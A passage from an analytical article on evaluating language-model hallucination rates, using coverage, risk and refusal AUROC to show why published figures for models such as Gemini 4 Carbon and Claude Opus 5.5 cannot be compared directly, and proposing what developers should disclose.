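Accuracy and hallucination rate give coverage, $c = a + h(1-a)$, and risk, $h(1-a)/c$, but not how many of the withheld answers were right. Suppose the model would have got a share $x$ of the declined questions right. Then its refusals have an AUROC of

$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{a}{a+x(1-c)}-\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a)+(1-x)(1-c)}\right).$$

For Gemini 4 Carbon, which declined about 37% of the questions, the result depends heavily on $x$.

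| Declined questions it would have got right | Accuracy if it had to answer everything | AUROC of its refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 60% | 81% | 0.74 |
| 93% | 93% | 0.50 |

All four rows fit Carbon's published figures. They range from the first, where Carbon declined only questions it would have got wrong, to the last, where it could have answered nearly every question correctly and declined at random. The last row is implausible for such a difficult test, but choosing among the other three requires knowing how many of the declined questions Carbon would have answered correctly.

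Even that wouldn't make a fair comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, because Opus answered many more questions. Suppose Opus withheld its least confident answers until it answered only 63% of the questions, as Carbon did. It would have to withhold answers to about 20% of all the questions. If 13 of those 20 percentage points were wrong answers and 7 were right, Opus would match Carbon on both accuracy and risk.

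To choose that well, Opus would need to separate its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.81, which is near the top of the usual range for confidence signals. Opus would have the lower risk at Carbon's coverage if its signal were better than that, and Carbon would if Opus's signal were much worse. The gap between their published hallucination rates, 50% and 11%, doesn't show which model has the lower risk at that coverage.

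### What developers would need to publish

Developers who claim fewer hallucinations should report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers for both the new model and the one it replaces. Both models need to answer the same questions, under the same instructions and at a stated effort setting. Partly correct answers need their own share, because counting them as abstentions hides some errors. Readers can use these figures to calculate coverage and risk and to make a comparison with random withholding.

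Developers should also make each model answer the questions it declined, and publish how many it gets right. This takes only a second run with a different instruction, like the one Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini. The results show how many right answers each model withheld by declining, and whether the newer model can answer more questions correctly than the older one. The older model's results on the same questions are a useful check, because training a model to abstain can make its forced answers less accurate.

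Developers should publish a risk-coverage curve with results at several confidence thresholds. Moon found that models often don't follow thresholds stated in the prompt, so producing the curve requires a confidence score for every answer.

These disclosures would resolve most of the uncertainty about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which declined about 23% of the questions. If it had answered those too and got 9% of them right, its total would be about 57%, close to its predecessor's, and its knowledge would have hardly changed. If it had got 30% of them right, its total would be about 62%, which would mean that its knowledge had grown but that it also declined more questions it could have answered correctly.

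A curve for Gemini 3 Pro would then show how reliable the older model could have been if Google had withheld its least confident answers. If its risk at 77% coverage were also 29%, withholding those answers would have been enough to match the newer model's reliability. If its risk at that coverage were higher, the newer model's answers or its choice of which questions to refuse must have improved, and the forced answers would help show which.
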